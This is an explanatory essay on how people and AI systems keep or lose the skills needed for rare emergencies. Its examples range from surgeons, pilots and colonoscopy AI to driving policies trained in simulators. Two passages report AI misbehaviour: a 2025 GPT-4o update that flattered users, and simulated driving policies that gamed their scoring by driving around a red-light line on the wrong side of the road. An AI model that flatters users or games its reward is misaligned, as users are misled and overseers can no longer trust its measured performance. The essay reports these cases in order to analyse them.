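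In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues, 2026), 25 medical students took an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. A year later, with almost no practice in between, they had kept about 76 per cent of their gain in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors, much more than the averages would predict. When they repeated the task after a five-minute break, their speed returned to its level at the end of the course. They also made fewer errors and their handling improved, but neither measure fully recovered.

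This quick relearning helps in most jobs, but it helps little in an emergency, where the first attempt may be the only one. It also means that many studies probably understate the loss. Tatel points out that researchers often report an average over several attempts, and people are already relearning by the second. In the microsurgery study, the students were allowed to warm up with six stitches before the original tests but not before the test a year later. Schildt and colleagues suggest this may have made the decay look worse than it was, but a test without a warm-up is more realistic for rare emergencies.

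### Emergency medicine and resuscitation

Emergency doctors may go years between performing some life-saving procedures. In *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of how well these doctors retain hands-on skills and found 37. Only two described retention or decay beyond a year. None covered cardiac pacing, lumbar puncture or opening the chest in the emergency department. Nearly all tested doctors on simulators, and only five were limited to fully qualified specialists.

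Most of the 37 studies evaluated training courses, and the researchers seem to have chosen when to run the follow-up test mainly for convenience. If doctors still perform well three months after a course, that shows only that any serious decline starts later. A hospital needs to know when the skill declines so it can schedule refreshers, but very few studies kept testing until the skill had visibly declined.

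Among the longer follow-ups, results differ by procedure. A study of 107 emergency doctors in France and French Guiana found that their skill at resuscitating children had declined six months after training and had fallen back to its starting level after four years. Among 113 American emergency physicians, those who had not taken a life-support course for more than two years did CPR as well as those who had taken one recently. This is probably because emergency physicians perform adult CPR at work but seldom have to resuscitate a child. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* reports a similar pattern. Knowledge scores were lower at later reassessments among nurses on general wards but did not differ significantly among critical-care nurses. The study did not trace the decline of individual nurses, so it is only suggestive.

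The clearest example of a rare procedure is the cricothyroidotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to let a patient breathe when nothing else has worked. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 46 US Navy medical corpsmen trained on a simulator and were retested once, after 6, 12 or 24 months. At 6 months, 7 of 22 (32 per cent) still met the standard, and at 12 months, 2 of 14 (14 per cent) did. At 24 months, 6 of 10 (60 per cent) met it, but that group had received one refresher session. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough. Even so, most of the corpsmen who had no refresher failed to meet the standard when retested at 6 or 12 months.

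A single skill can also decay unevenly. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in children's CPR, includes a study of 194 hospital staff. Just after training, 97 per cent of their chest compressions met the standard for rate. One to three months later, only 66 per cent did. Compliance with the standards for depth and recoil (letting the chest rise fully between compressions) stayed at 94 per cent or more. A metronome could correct the rate, so it helps to know which part of a skill has decayed before repeating the whole course.

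The timing of practice matters as well as the amount. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, randomly assigned 475 nursing students to four practice sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Three months after the training, students whose sessions were spread out had better compression depth than those whose sessions were bunched together. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed this trial and 19 other studies, and the others that examined spacing generally agreed. Several of the 20 had weaknesses such as incomplete reporting, although Lee rated Oermann's trial at low risk of bias.

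### Why a frozen network keeps its abilities

A neural network, such as a driving policy, contains adjustable numbers called *weights*. The network is *frozen* once engineers stop adjusting them. Neither using a frozen network nor leaving it idle changes its weights. If a frozen policy brakes correctly for a sofa in the road today, it will brake the same way for the same sensor readings in ten years, even if it never encounters one in between. Differences in how computer chips round numbers can alter the result slightly, but they don't accumulate with disuse.

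Unlike the corpsmen's skill, a frozen network's does not depend on recent practice, which is an advantage when events are rare. But freezing also preserves mistakes and gaps. A person who handles an unusual case badly can learn from it immediately, whereas a frozen network will repeat the error until engineers change the network. Machines lose abilities too, mainly because of such changes.

### Catastrophic forgetting

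A neural network trained on a new task can lose an earlier ability, sometimes almost completely. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after training a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. Within a few rounds of the second training, the network got nearly all of the first sums wrong. People seldom lose an old skill so abruptly by learning a related one.

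It happens because the same weights serve many abilities. A toy driving policy with only two weights, a and b, shows the mechanism:

braking = a × (something is ahead) + b × (it is steam)

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false. Engineers first train the policy to brake fully (a value of 1) for a stopped car. Training ends with a = 1 and b = 0. The policy then also brakes fully for steam rising from a manhole, because 1 + 0 = 1.

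To fix this, the engineers train the policy further using only examples of steam, for which the correct braking is 0. Both brackets equal 1 for steam, so both weights contribute equally to the error, and the training program lowers them by equal amounts. It stops at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, where the braking for steam is 0. But the braking for a stopped car has halved, to 0.5, even though the second round of training included no cars.

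The policy could have handled both cases. With a = 1 and b = −1, it would brake fully for cars and not at all for steam. Training on steam alone did not steer it to those values because that training never penalised a weak response to cars. In a real network, billions of weights overlap in ways that are much harder to see. Rare abilities are at particular risk of being lost because ordinary examples in the new training may never exercise them.

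Engineers can counter this forgetting with *rehearsal*, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the toy policy is trained on stopped cars as well as steam, any fall in *a* produces an error on the cars, which pushes *a* back up. Training then settles at *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. Rehearsal is the closest machine equivalent to a refresher course, but engineers have to provide it during retraining, when the old ability is at risk, rather than at fixed intervals afterwards.

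Rehearsal can take up a fairly small share of training. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) continued training language models on a large amount of new text. They made old text 5 per cent of the training data when switching from one English collection to another, and 25 per cent when switching from English to German. Combined with a suitable schedule for the size of the training steps, this produced models about as good as ones trained from scratch on the old and new text together, with much less computing. However, they judged the models by broad averages, which are a poor measure of how models handle rare events. To protect a rare ability, engineers would have to train the model on it much more often than it is needed.

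The method of retraining also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models that learned a new task by imitating supplied answers with models that learned it by trying their own answers and being rewarded for good ones. When both had learned the new task equally well, the models that learned by trial had forgotten less. The researchers' explanation is that a model learning from its own attempts stays closer to its original behaviour. Forgetting can therefore be a matter of degree, as it was for the driving model that Theodoridis and colleagues trained to brake hard.

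### Updates that break things

A *regression* occurs when a new version of a system fails at something the old version did correctly. Catastrophic forgetting is one cause, but regressions also occur when the weights stay the same. A network depends on other software to prepare its inputs, run its calculations and carry out its decisions, and an error in that software can make an unchanged network perform badly.

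In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models complained that the models' answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the software and hardware set-up that served the models. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Anthropic's routine evaluations had not revealed the decline users reported.

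To find regressions before release, engineers run *regression tests*, a fixed set of situations that every new version must handle. They need to compare versions situation by situation, because the average can rise even when some results get worse. Suppose an old version of a car's driving software passes 9,000 of 10,000 simulated scenarios. The new version fixes 300 of the failures but fails 100 scenarios that the old one passed, so the score rises from 90 to 92 per cent. The pass mark that Kusano and colleagues describe for Waymo's software applies to groups of similar scenarios, so by itself it could allow a new failure in one scenario if the others in its group improved.

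Regression tests also cover only what somebody thought of testing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The results of its standard tests had looked good, and although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, the tests used to decide the release included none specifically for flattery.

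Engineers can keep a test for each rare event they foresee and run them all overnight, which is far more thorough than a pilot's periodic simulator session. But they have no tests for events they didn't foresee, so if retraining weakens a general ability that would have helped the system cope with one, they may learn of the loss only when the event happens. Pilots' examiners have a similar problem, but training on a new radio doesn't usually worsen a pilot's judgement about weather.

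### When the world changes and the model doesn't

A frozen model can also become less competent because the situations it is used in change, even if its weights and software stay the same. This is called distribution shift over time. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an automatic alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because it kept going off without good reason. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, while the model behind the alarm was still making the same calculations.

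Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from fields such as healthcare, transport and finance, then tested them on later data. Performance deteriorated with age in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes gradually and sometimes suddenly after a long stable period. These were mostly small forecasting models, so the percentage may not apply to a driving policy, but the cause, which is that the world changes after training, applies to any frozen system. For example, new kinds of scooter appear, a city repaints its junctions, and police officers start using a different hand signal.

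People who work every day absorb many such changes without noticing, but the skills they don't use go out of date, just as a model does. A doctor who last learned a resuscitation procedure ten years ago may remember it perfectly and still be following outdated guidelines. Retraining helps both people and models, but it can also weaken a model's older abilities.

### What automation does to human practice

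In most aircraft and many hospitals, people and machines work together, and the machine affects how much practice the person gets. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable. They automate the parts they understand well enough to program and leave the operator the rest, along with the duty of taking over when the automation fails.

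The operator therefore handles the hardest moments but loses the routine work that would have been practice for them. Bainbridge added that someone who takes over suddenly also lacks the feel for the current state of the process that operators develop by controlling it. Watching is a poor substitute, since even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. She noted that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once operated them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automation, which needs a human least often, may need the greatest investment in training operators. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impossible.

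Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended the argument in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The automation of the 1980s mainly took over control tasks, whereas AI takes over judgements. A learned system may also change with retraining, so what users have learned about where it fails can become outdated. Endsley argues that the more capable such a system is, the less able people become to compensate for its shortcomings, and that its limits and biases are harder to see than a conventional machine's. A person may therefore lack practice at the task and also be unsure when to step in.

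When the airspeed readings failed on Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, where an airliner is sensitive to control inputs. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in manual flying at that altitude. They had also had little chance to learn it at work, because the autopilot normally did the flying there.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested which abilities decline by asking 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track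 of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who reported more mind-wandering while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

The experiment tested only 16 pilots and had no earlier test of the same people, so it cannot prove that automation caused the weaknesses. But it suggests that the usual worry about pilots' "stick and rudder" skills focuses on the wrong skills. It also shows a limit of Tatel and Ackerman's figures, which describe skills with a physical component. Recognising a failed instrument is mainly a mental skill, and it is closer to what an unforeseen event demands.

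### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence in medicine comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) reports on 19 doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced.

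Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

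Other changes at the clinics make the cause uncertain. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths with or without AI (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

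The measured rates of skill decay support that doubt. The doctors kept practising, since they did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. If the drop is real, it probably reflects a change of habit more than a lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to assistance may become less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking the growths. A habit like that could form within weeks, and might be easier to reverse than a lost ability.

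Two details in the results suggest other causes. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had found before they had it. A change in workload or in the mix of patients, for example, may therefore have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on, although the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The drop was also largest at the two clinics with the highest initial rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

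Longer studies have not confirmed the effect. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. After the centre introduced AI, the doctors did not get worse at detection without it, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI system, so the results call for some caution. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked for direct evidence that clinicians get worse after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study.

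In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who stop searching every frame may be turning their attention to other useful work, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They thought this becomes dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended regular sessions with the AI switched off, which is close to Bainbridge's advice about manual control in every shift, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In reply, three of the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. They also cited research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills, which suggests that Casner's more reassuring result about hand-flying may not hold for all pilots.

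### Machines as backup for people

A person is usually the backup for an automated system, although people are badly suited to the role. A backup has to stay ready through long periods when nothing happens, then immediately perform a rarely used skill. International rules for automated lane-keeping in cars require the system to give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before it begins to stop the car, but a startled person's thinking may be impaired for longer than that. Driverless taxi companies avoid the sudden handover by having the car stop or ask remote staff for help.

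The reverse arrangement leaves the routine work to the person and the emergency to the machine. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, can land certain small aircraft without a pilot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot appears unresponsive. It selects an airport, taking account of weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its planned landing over the radio in a synthetic voice, lands, and stops the aircraft on the runway.

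On 20 December 2025 it did this in a real emergency for the first time. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure. At high altitude this can make a crew lose consciousness. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The system activated automatically, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely.

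The pilots were conscious throughout. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they decided to leave Autoland on and monitor it because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. Meanwhile, the system was transmitting a message to air traffic control that the pilot was incapacitated. It could not take over only part of the work, so the crew had to either leave it in full control or switch it off.

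Autoland had gone more than five years without landing an aircraft in an emergency. A pilot who had not landed for that long would need retraining, whereas the program needed only working equipment and up-to-date information about airports and terrain. Pilots with Autoland on board still do the ordinary flying, so they lose little practice. But one success is weak evidence of reliability, and Garmin's engineers had foreseen that a pilot might become unable to fly and had designed for it in detail. The crew left Autoland on partly because they did not know what else might be wrong with the aircraft. If something else had failed that the program could not handle, they would have had to take over.

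## Practice on simulated emergencies

Refresher courses for pilots and rehearsal for neural networks both require examples of emergencies, and most examples of rare ones have to come from a simulator. AI systems get far more of this practice than people do. How much it helps them depends on how varied the practice is and how closely the simulator matches the real world.

### How much practice each side gets

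Airline pilots typically return to the simulator once or twice a year for a few sessions of about four hours. Four sessions a year would give a pilot 16 hours of practice, or 640 hours over a 40-year career. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles. At 25 miles an hour, 20 billion miles would take 800 million hours, more than a million times the pilot's career total.

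That ratio overstates the machine's advantage, because a policy learns much less from each attempt than a person does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple and checked at intervals whether its cars could merge from several lanes into one to get past an obstruction. After 3 million kilometres of simulated driving, cars that started in the leftmost lane still sometimes failed. By 90 million, all the cars merged reliably. A human learner can usually do this within a few thousand kilometres.

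### One round of machine practice

Suppose that engineers want a policy to cope with a lorry that drops its load on the road ahead. Practice then goes through five steps:

1. *Generate a scenario.* An engineer, a recording or another model supplies the road, the vehicles with their speeds, and the moment when the load falls.
2. *Let the policy act.* Several times a second, the simulator gives the policy the information it would have on the road. The policy chooses how to brake and steer, and the simulator moves every vehicle accordingly.
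3. *Score the result.* A program adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions and other faults.
4. *Adjust the policy.* The training program changes the weights to make actions that turned out well more likely.
5. *Search for harder cases.* The next scenarios concentrate on whatever the policy still does badly.

The second step works properly only if the other road users react. Waymo compares replaying a recording to stepping into a video, because the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the policy does. If the policy brakes for the fallen load, the recorded car behind drives into the policy's car, although a real driver would have braked too. In *closed-loop simulation*, the other vehicles respond to the policy's actions, and their responses affect what the policy meets next.

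The scoring rule determines which outcomes the policy learns to favour or avoid. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a study from the University of Tartu in Estonia, used a typical rule. A car earned 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached and lost up to 1 + 0.1v points for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. It could therefore lose 2.5 points in a collision at 15 metres per second, as many as it earned by reaching ten waypoints. Smaller rewards and penalties covered lane position and harsh acceleration.

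To adjust the policy, the training program compares the score that followed an action with the score that a second network had predicted:

advantage = score earned − score predicted

If the policy brakes for the load and does better than predicted, the advantage is positive and the program makes braking more likely in similar situations. On an empty straight road, the score is almost as predicted, so the advantage is close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that uneventful driving came to dominate their training, so they discarded up to 80 per cent of the samples and kept those with larger advantages. Discarding samples this way partly solves the problem that rare situations barely affect an average.

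The search for harder cases can also be automatic. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a second model controls another vehicle and tries to make the policy score badly. It proposes several plausible paths for that vehicle, and the program picks one at random with a probability that depends on J, the score it expects the policy to earn:

probability of a path ∝ exp(−J ÷ τ)

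Suppose the policy would earn 10 points if the lorry drove steadily, 8 if it braked and 2 if it swerved. With τ = 2, the program picks the swerve 94 per cent of the time. With τ = 10, it does so only half the time, so the policy also keeps practising the easier cases. As the policy improves, its weak points change, and the program retrains the adversary to find the new ones. It also penalises the adversary for behaviour too far from normal traffic, since the policy learns nothing useful from being rammed by a car that appears from nowhere. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes related work in which a teacher policy learns to create scenarios that are difficult but solvable.

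### Estimating rare failures with importance sampling

Engineers also use simulators to estimate how often their software will crash, but this takes a huge number of ordinary runs when crashes are rare. If the runs produce k crashes, the estimated crash rate is typically off by about 1 ÷ √k of the rate itself. Reducing the error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 crashes, which means about 100 million runs if the software crashes once in a million.

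*Importance sampling* reduces this number by making dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change:

estimated crash rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ f(s) × p(s) ÷ q(s)

The sum covers all N simulated runs. For a run of scenario s, f(s) is 1 if the software crashed and 0 if it didn't, p(s) is how often the scenario occurs on real roads, and q(s) is how often it occurs in the simulator.

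Suppose that a lorry drops its load in one run in 20,000 under normal conditions, and that the software crashes in one in 50 of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then one in a million. If engineers make the load fall in half of all runs, the software crashes in 1 per cent of runs, so 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Falling loads are now 10,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as only 1 ÷ 10,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is therefore 100 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. The estimate has an error of about 10 per cent, and plain sampling would need 100 million runs to match it.

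This works well because every crash has the same weight. If the engineers had made falling mattresses more common but not falling pipes, the occasional pipe crash would have had a very large weight and made the estimate unstable. The engineers also need to know p(s). If loads really fall in one run in 10,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. A type of crash that never occurs in the simulator adds nothing to the sum, however often it happens on real roads.

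For training, engineers can leave out the correction, because they want the policy to practise falling loads more often than it will meet them.

### Waymo's simulator and its automated critic

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, is a *generative simulator*, a model that produces artificial scenes that respond to actions taken in them. It is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on ordinary video, so Waymo trained it further to also produce lidar (laser-scanner) readings that match the video. The simulator can show the driving software an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur or a tumbleweed the size of a car.

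Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can write a prompt that changes the weather or the time of day, or that describes an entirely new scene. They can edit the layout to move other road users or change the traffic lights. They can also rerun a recorded drive with different actions by the car, for instance to check whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. Simulators that only reconstruct recorded scenes break down when the new route strays too far from the original, because no camera saw the street from there. A generative model fills in the missing view with a guess. Waymo's announcement includes videos of these guesses but no measurements of their accuracy.

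Nobody could watch billions of simulated miles, so Waymo also built an automated *critic*, a model that flags unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops that use the critic. In the inner loop, the driving software practises in the simulator and learns from rewards and penalties based on the critic's judgements. In the outer loop, the critic searches the fleet's records from real roads for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments, trains the software on them, and tests the new version in the simulator before releasing it. Real journeys can therefore supply situations that the engineers did not think of, and the simulator can repeat them with variations.

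According to the 2025 account, Waymo's driver, simulator and critic all derive from the same underlying model. If that model misjudges a hazard, the software may drive into it and the critic may not flag the error. This may limit the critic's ability to do what Waymo argues a good critic does, which is to stop the driving software from evaluating itself. Waymo reduces the overlap by adapting the model separately for each job, and basing the newer simulator on Genie 3 may reduce it further. The best safeguard is evidence that doesn't depend on the critic, such as crash reports and complaints from fire crews.

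### Self-play

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their policy without any examples of human driving, using *self-play*, in which copies of one policy control all the road users and learn from their encounters with each other. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the practice gets harder without anybody designing it to, because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy.

Their simulator, Gigaflow, placed up to 150 road users at a time on randomly distorted versions of eight artificial maps. Each road user had its own destination and mixture of rewards, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Each car could detect its neighbours' positions and speeds but not their destinations or rewards, so the policy had to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers.

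A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000. The trained policy then drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents in the simulator. This figure is not comparable with the rate for American drivers, who have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres, because every other road user in the simulated test was a copy of the same policy with its settings adjusted for safety. The simulated cars also received one another's positions directly rather than finding them in camera images.

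Tests in other researchers' simulators are better evidence. In one simulator that starts from recorded real traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that the policy was at fault in five, which it could have avoided. In the rest, either another simulated car made the collision unavoidable, for instance by swerving into the policy's car, or the scenario began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian. The policy also beat the best previous results on all three sets of tests, although each competing system was specialised for one set.

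Self-play may be especially useful for emergencies that rarely appear in recordings. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared camera-based policies that learned from a self-play driver with policies that only imitated recorded behaviour. After adaptation to realistic images, the self-play version scored 14.6 points higher on a driving benchmark. The imitation-only version sometimes failed behind a car slowing to a stop, because its training rarely included the dangerous moments before a stop. Theodoridis and colleagues' driving models, which detected pedestrians but did not brake for them, probably had the same gap in their training.

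The weakness of self-play is that the copies may not behave like other road users. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way can drift from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. Copies could, for example, settle on a way of taking turns at a junction that no human driver would recognise. *SHRED* (2026) adds that Gigaflow's pedestrians, cyclists and cars all obey the same equations of motion. A simulated pedestrian steers like a small vehicle and cannot step sideways, so the policy gets poor practice for real pedestrians who do.

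### Learning the simulator's mistakes

A policy that practises for thousands of simulated years has many chances to discover actions that score well for the wrong reasons. Sisask and colleagues saw this when they tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu. In early experiments, their cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the simulator put no limit on tyre grip, so the researchers added one.

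In the Tartu simulator, a red light was represented by a line across the lane, and a car lost points for crossing it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars learned to drive around it on the wrong side of the road. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in a separate simulator called CARLA. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the Tartu simulator, penalised cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not yet fully entered the junction. On one set of CARLA routes, the Tartu policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Sisask and colleagues could not explain why Gigaflow had so few red-light violations when its rule seemed very similar to theirs.

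Pilots can also learn false lessons from a simulator. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 crashed in Queens, New York, killing 265 people. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, the first officer responded to another aircraft's wake with such excessive rudder inputs that the tail fin broke off. In findings that the FAA (2022) republished, the board criticised an exercise in the airline's simulator training. The exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of the effects of wake turbulence, and encouraged control strategies that would produce a very different response in flight than in the simulator. The first officer's existing tendency to overreact to turbulence and the aircraft's unusually sensitive rudder also contributed. The board suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a simple computer display, might sometimes be a safer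 way to teach awareness, since it is less likely to teach something false.

A pilot usually picks up errors from a simulator by believing what it shows, while a driving policy picks them up by trying millions of actions and keeping those that score well. Extra practice can therefore make the policy better at exploiting the simulator without making it any better at driving.

Instructors call practice that leaves a pilot less safe *negative training*. Some worry that letting pilots fly through a series of alarms into a stall, in order to practise the recovery, will teach them to ignore alarms. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this with 40 airline pilots. Half flew into the stall themselves, while the other half took over in a stall that had already begun and recovered immediately. When a surprise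 stall followed, the pilots who had practised flying past the alarms did not react measurably more slowly than the others. They pushed the nose down more gently, which may mean they were less startled but can also make the aircraft lose more height, and they felt more time pressure. They were also somewhat better at telling real stalls from false alarms, though that difference could have been due to chance.

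### The gap between simulator and reality

Even a carefully built simulator gets some details wrong, such as how quickly a motor responds or how much a camera image blurs. A policy that depends on those details may fail in the real world. One way to prevent this is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy cannot rely on any setting being exact.

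Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the effect of randomization on small racing drones. They estimated a real drone's physical properties from flight data and trained several policies in simulation. For 10 per cent randomization, they multiplied each property by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1. Each policy trained for 100 million time steps, or about 12 days of flying, and then made three 12-second flights with the real drone through the gates of a figure-of-eight course. The table gives the results for the smaller of their two drones.

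| Randomization in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in reality | Average real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 6.5 m/s |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 7.1 m/s |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 6.5 m/s |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 6.4 m/s |
| Wide enough to cover both drones | 42 | 31 | 6.4 m/s |

The policy trained without variation earned the most points in simulation but could not complete the real course. Ten per cent variation closed most of the gap between simulated and real performance. Further variation made the policies more cautious, and they passed slightly fewer gates. Each policy made only three short flights. An external camera system also gave the drone its exact position, so the experiment covers only errors in the physics.

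Engineers can randomize how the simulated scene looks when training drones that navigate by camera. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) reports that varying the lighting helped most and varying the shape of the gates helped least. The simulated gates already looked like the real ones, but the lighting and surroundings did not. Variation is therefore most useful where the simulator is least accurate, and engineers may not know in advance where that is.

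The Tartu researchers used the same method. They varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent and hid the values from the policy. Without this variation, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

### Scenarios that nobody generated

Randomization covers only the settings that engineers decide to vary, within the range they choose. Ferede and colleagues' policies for the smaller drone crashed in almost every simulated flight with the larger one, even after training with 30 per cent variation, because the larger drone's properties lay outside that range. The policy trained on a range covering both drones could fly either, but choosing that range required knowing about the larger drone.

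Roadworks are a similar case for driving software. They are common enough that every driver knows them, but their layouts are irregular, and the test fleets that collect data in a few cities record too few of them. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned ordinary dashcam videos into simulated scenes and used 2,201 of these scenes, from 17 American cities, to test software that plans a car's path. The software received the exact positions of all objects, so it did not have to recognise cones or barriers.

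Three learned planners, trained on a million recorded driving scenarios, scored between 18 and 33 out of 100. A planner based on hand-written rules scored 53. Combining the best learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism raised its score from 33 to 58. Cummings argued that such combinations would not solve the problem of uncertainty, and this one, despite the large improvement, still scored well below 100. The human drivers' own routes scored above 90, but the researchers had kept only scenes that met this standard. The planners often failed to change lanes where the temporary layout required it. In some scenes that meant crossing a double yellow line, which is normally forbidden.

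Dashcam footage can extend practice to situations that engineers did not imagine, but only if somebody has already encountered and filmed them. A written prompt can describe a scene that has never happened, but somebody has to think of it. Automatic searches can find dangerous combinations without a person's help, though only among the scenes their generator can produce.

Generating a scene also does not guarantee that the software learns the right response to it. Waymo could simulate a flooded street but still had to issue a recall over flooded roads. The company says no amount of simulation can replace the range of situations its cars encounter when driving autonomously.

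### Predictable drills and varied ones

Pilots' simulator practice is often less varied than it could be, partly because regulators require standard tests. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams examined the consequences in a 2013 study that gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots three abnormal events from their regular training in a realistic simulator. The pilots responded well and similarly when the events came as they did in training, but their responses were worse and varied greatly between pilots when the same events came unexpectedly.

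Geven argues in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, that routine drills don't give pilots practice in recognising an emergency in its different forms. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail doesn't have to work out what has happened. The study cannot separate the effect of this lack of practice from the effect of surprise, which makes pilots reframe the situation before they can use what they know. Perfect performance in a predictable drill was a poor guide to performance outside it, as it was for the drone policy that practised without variation.

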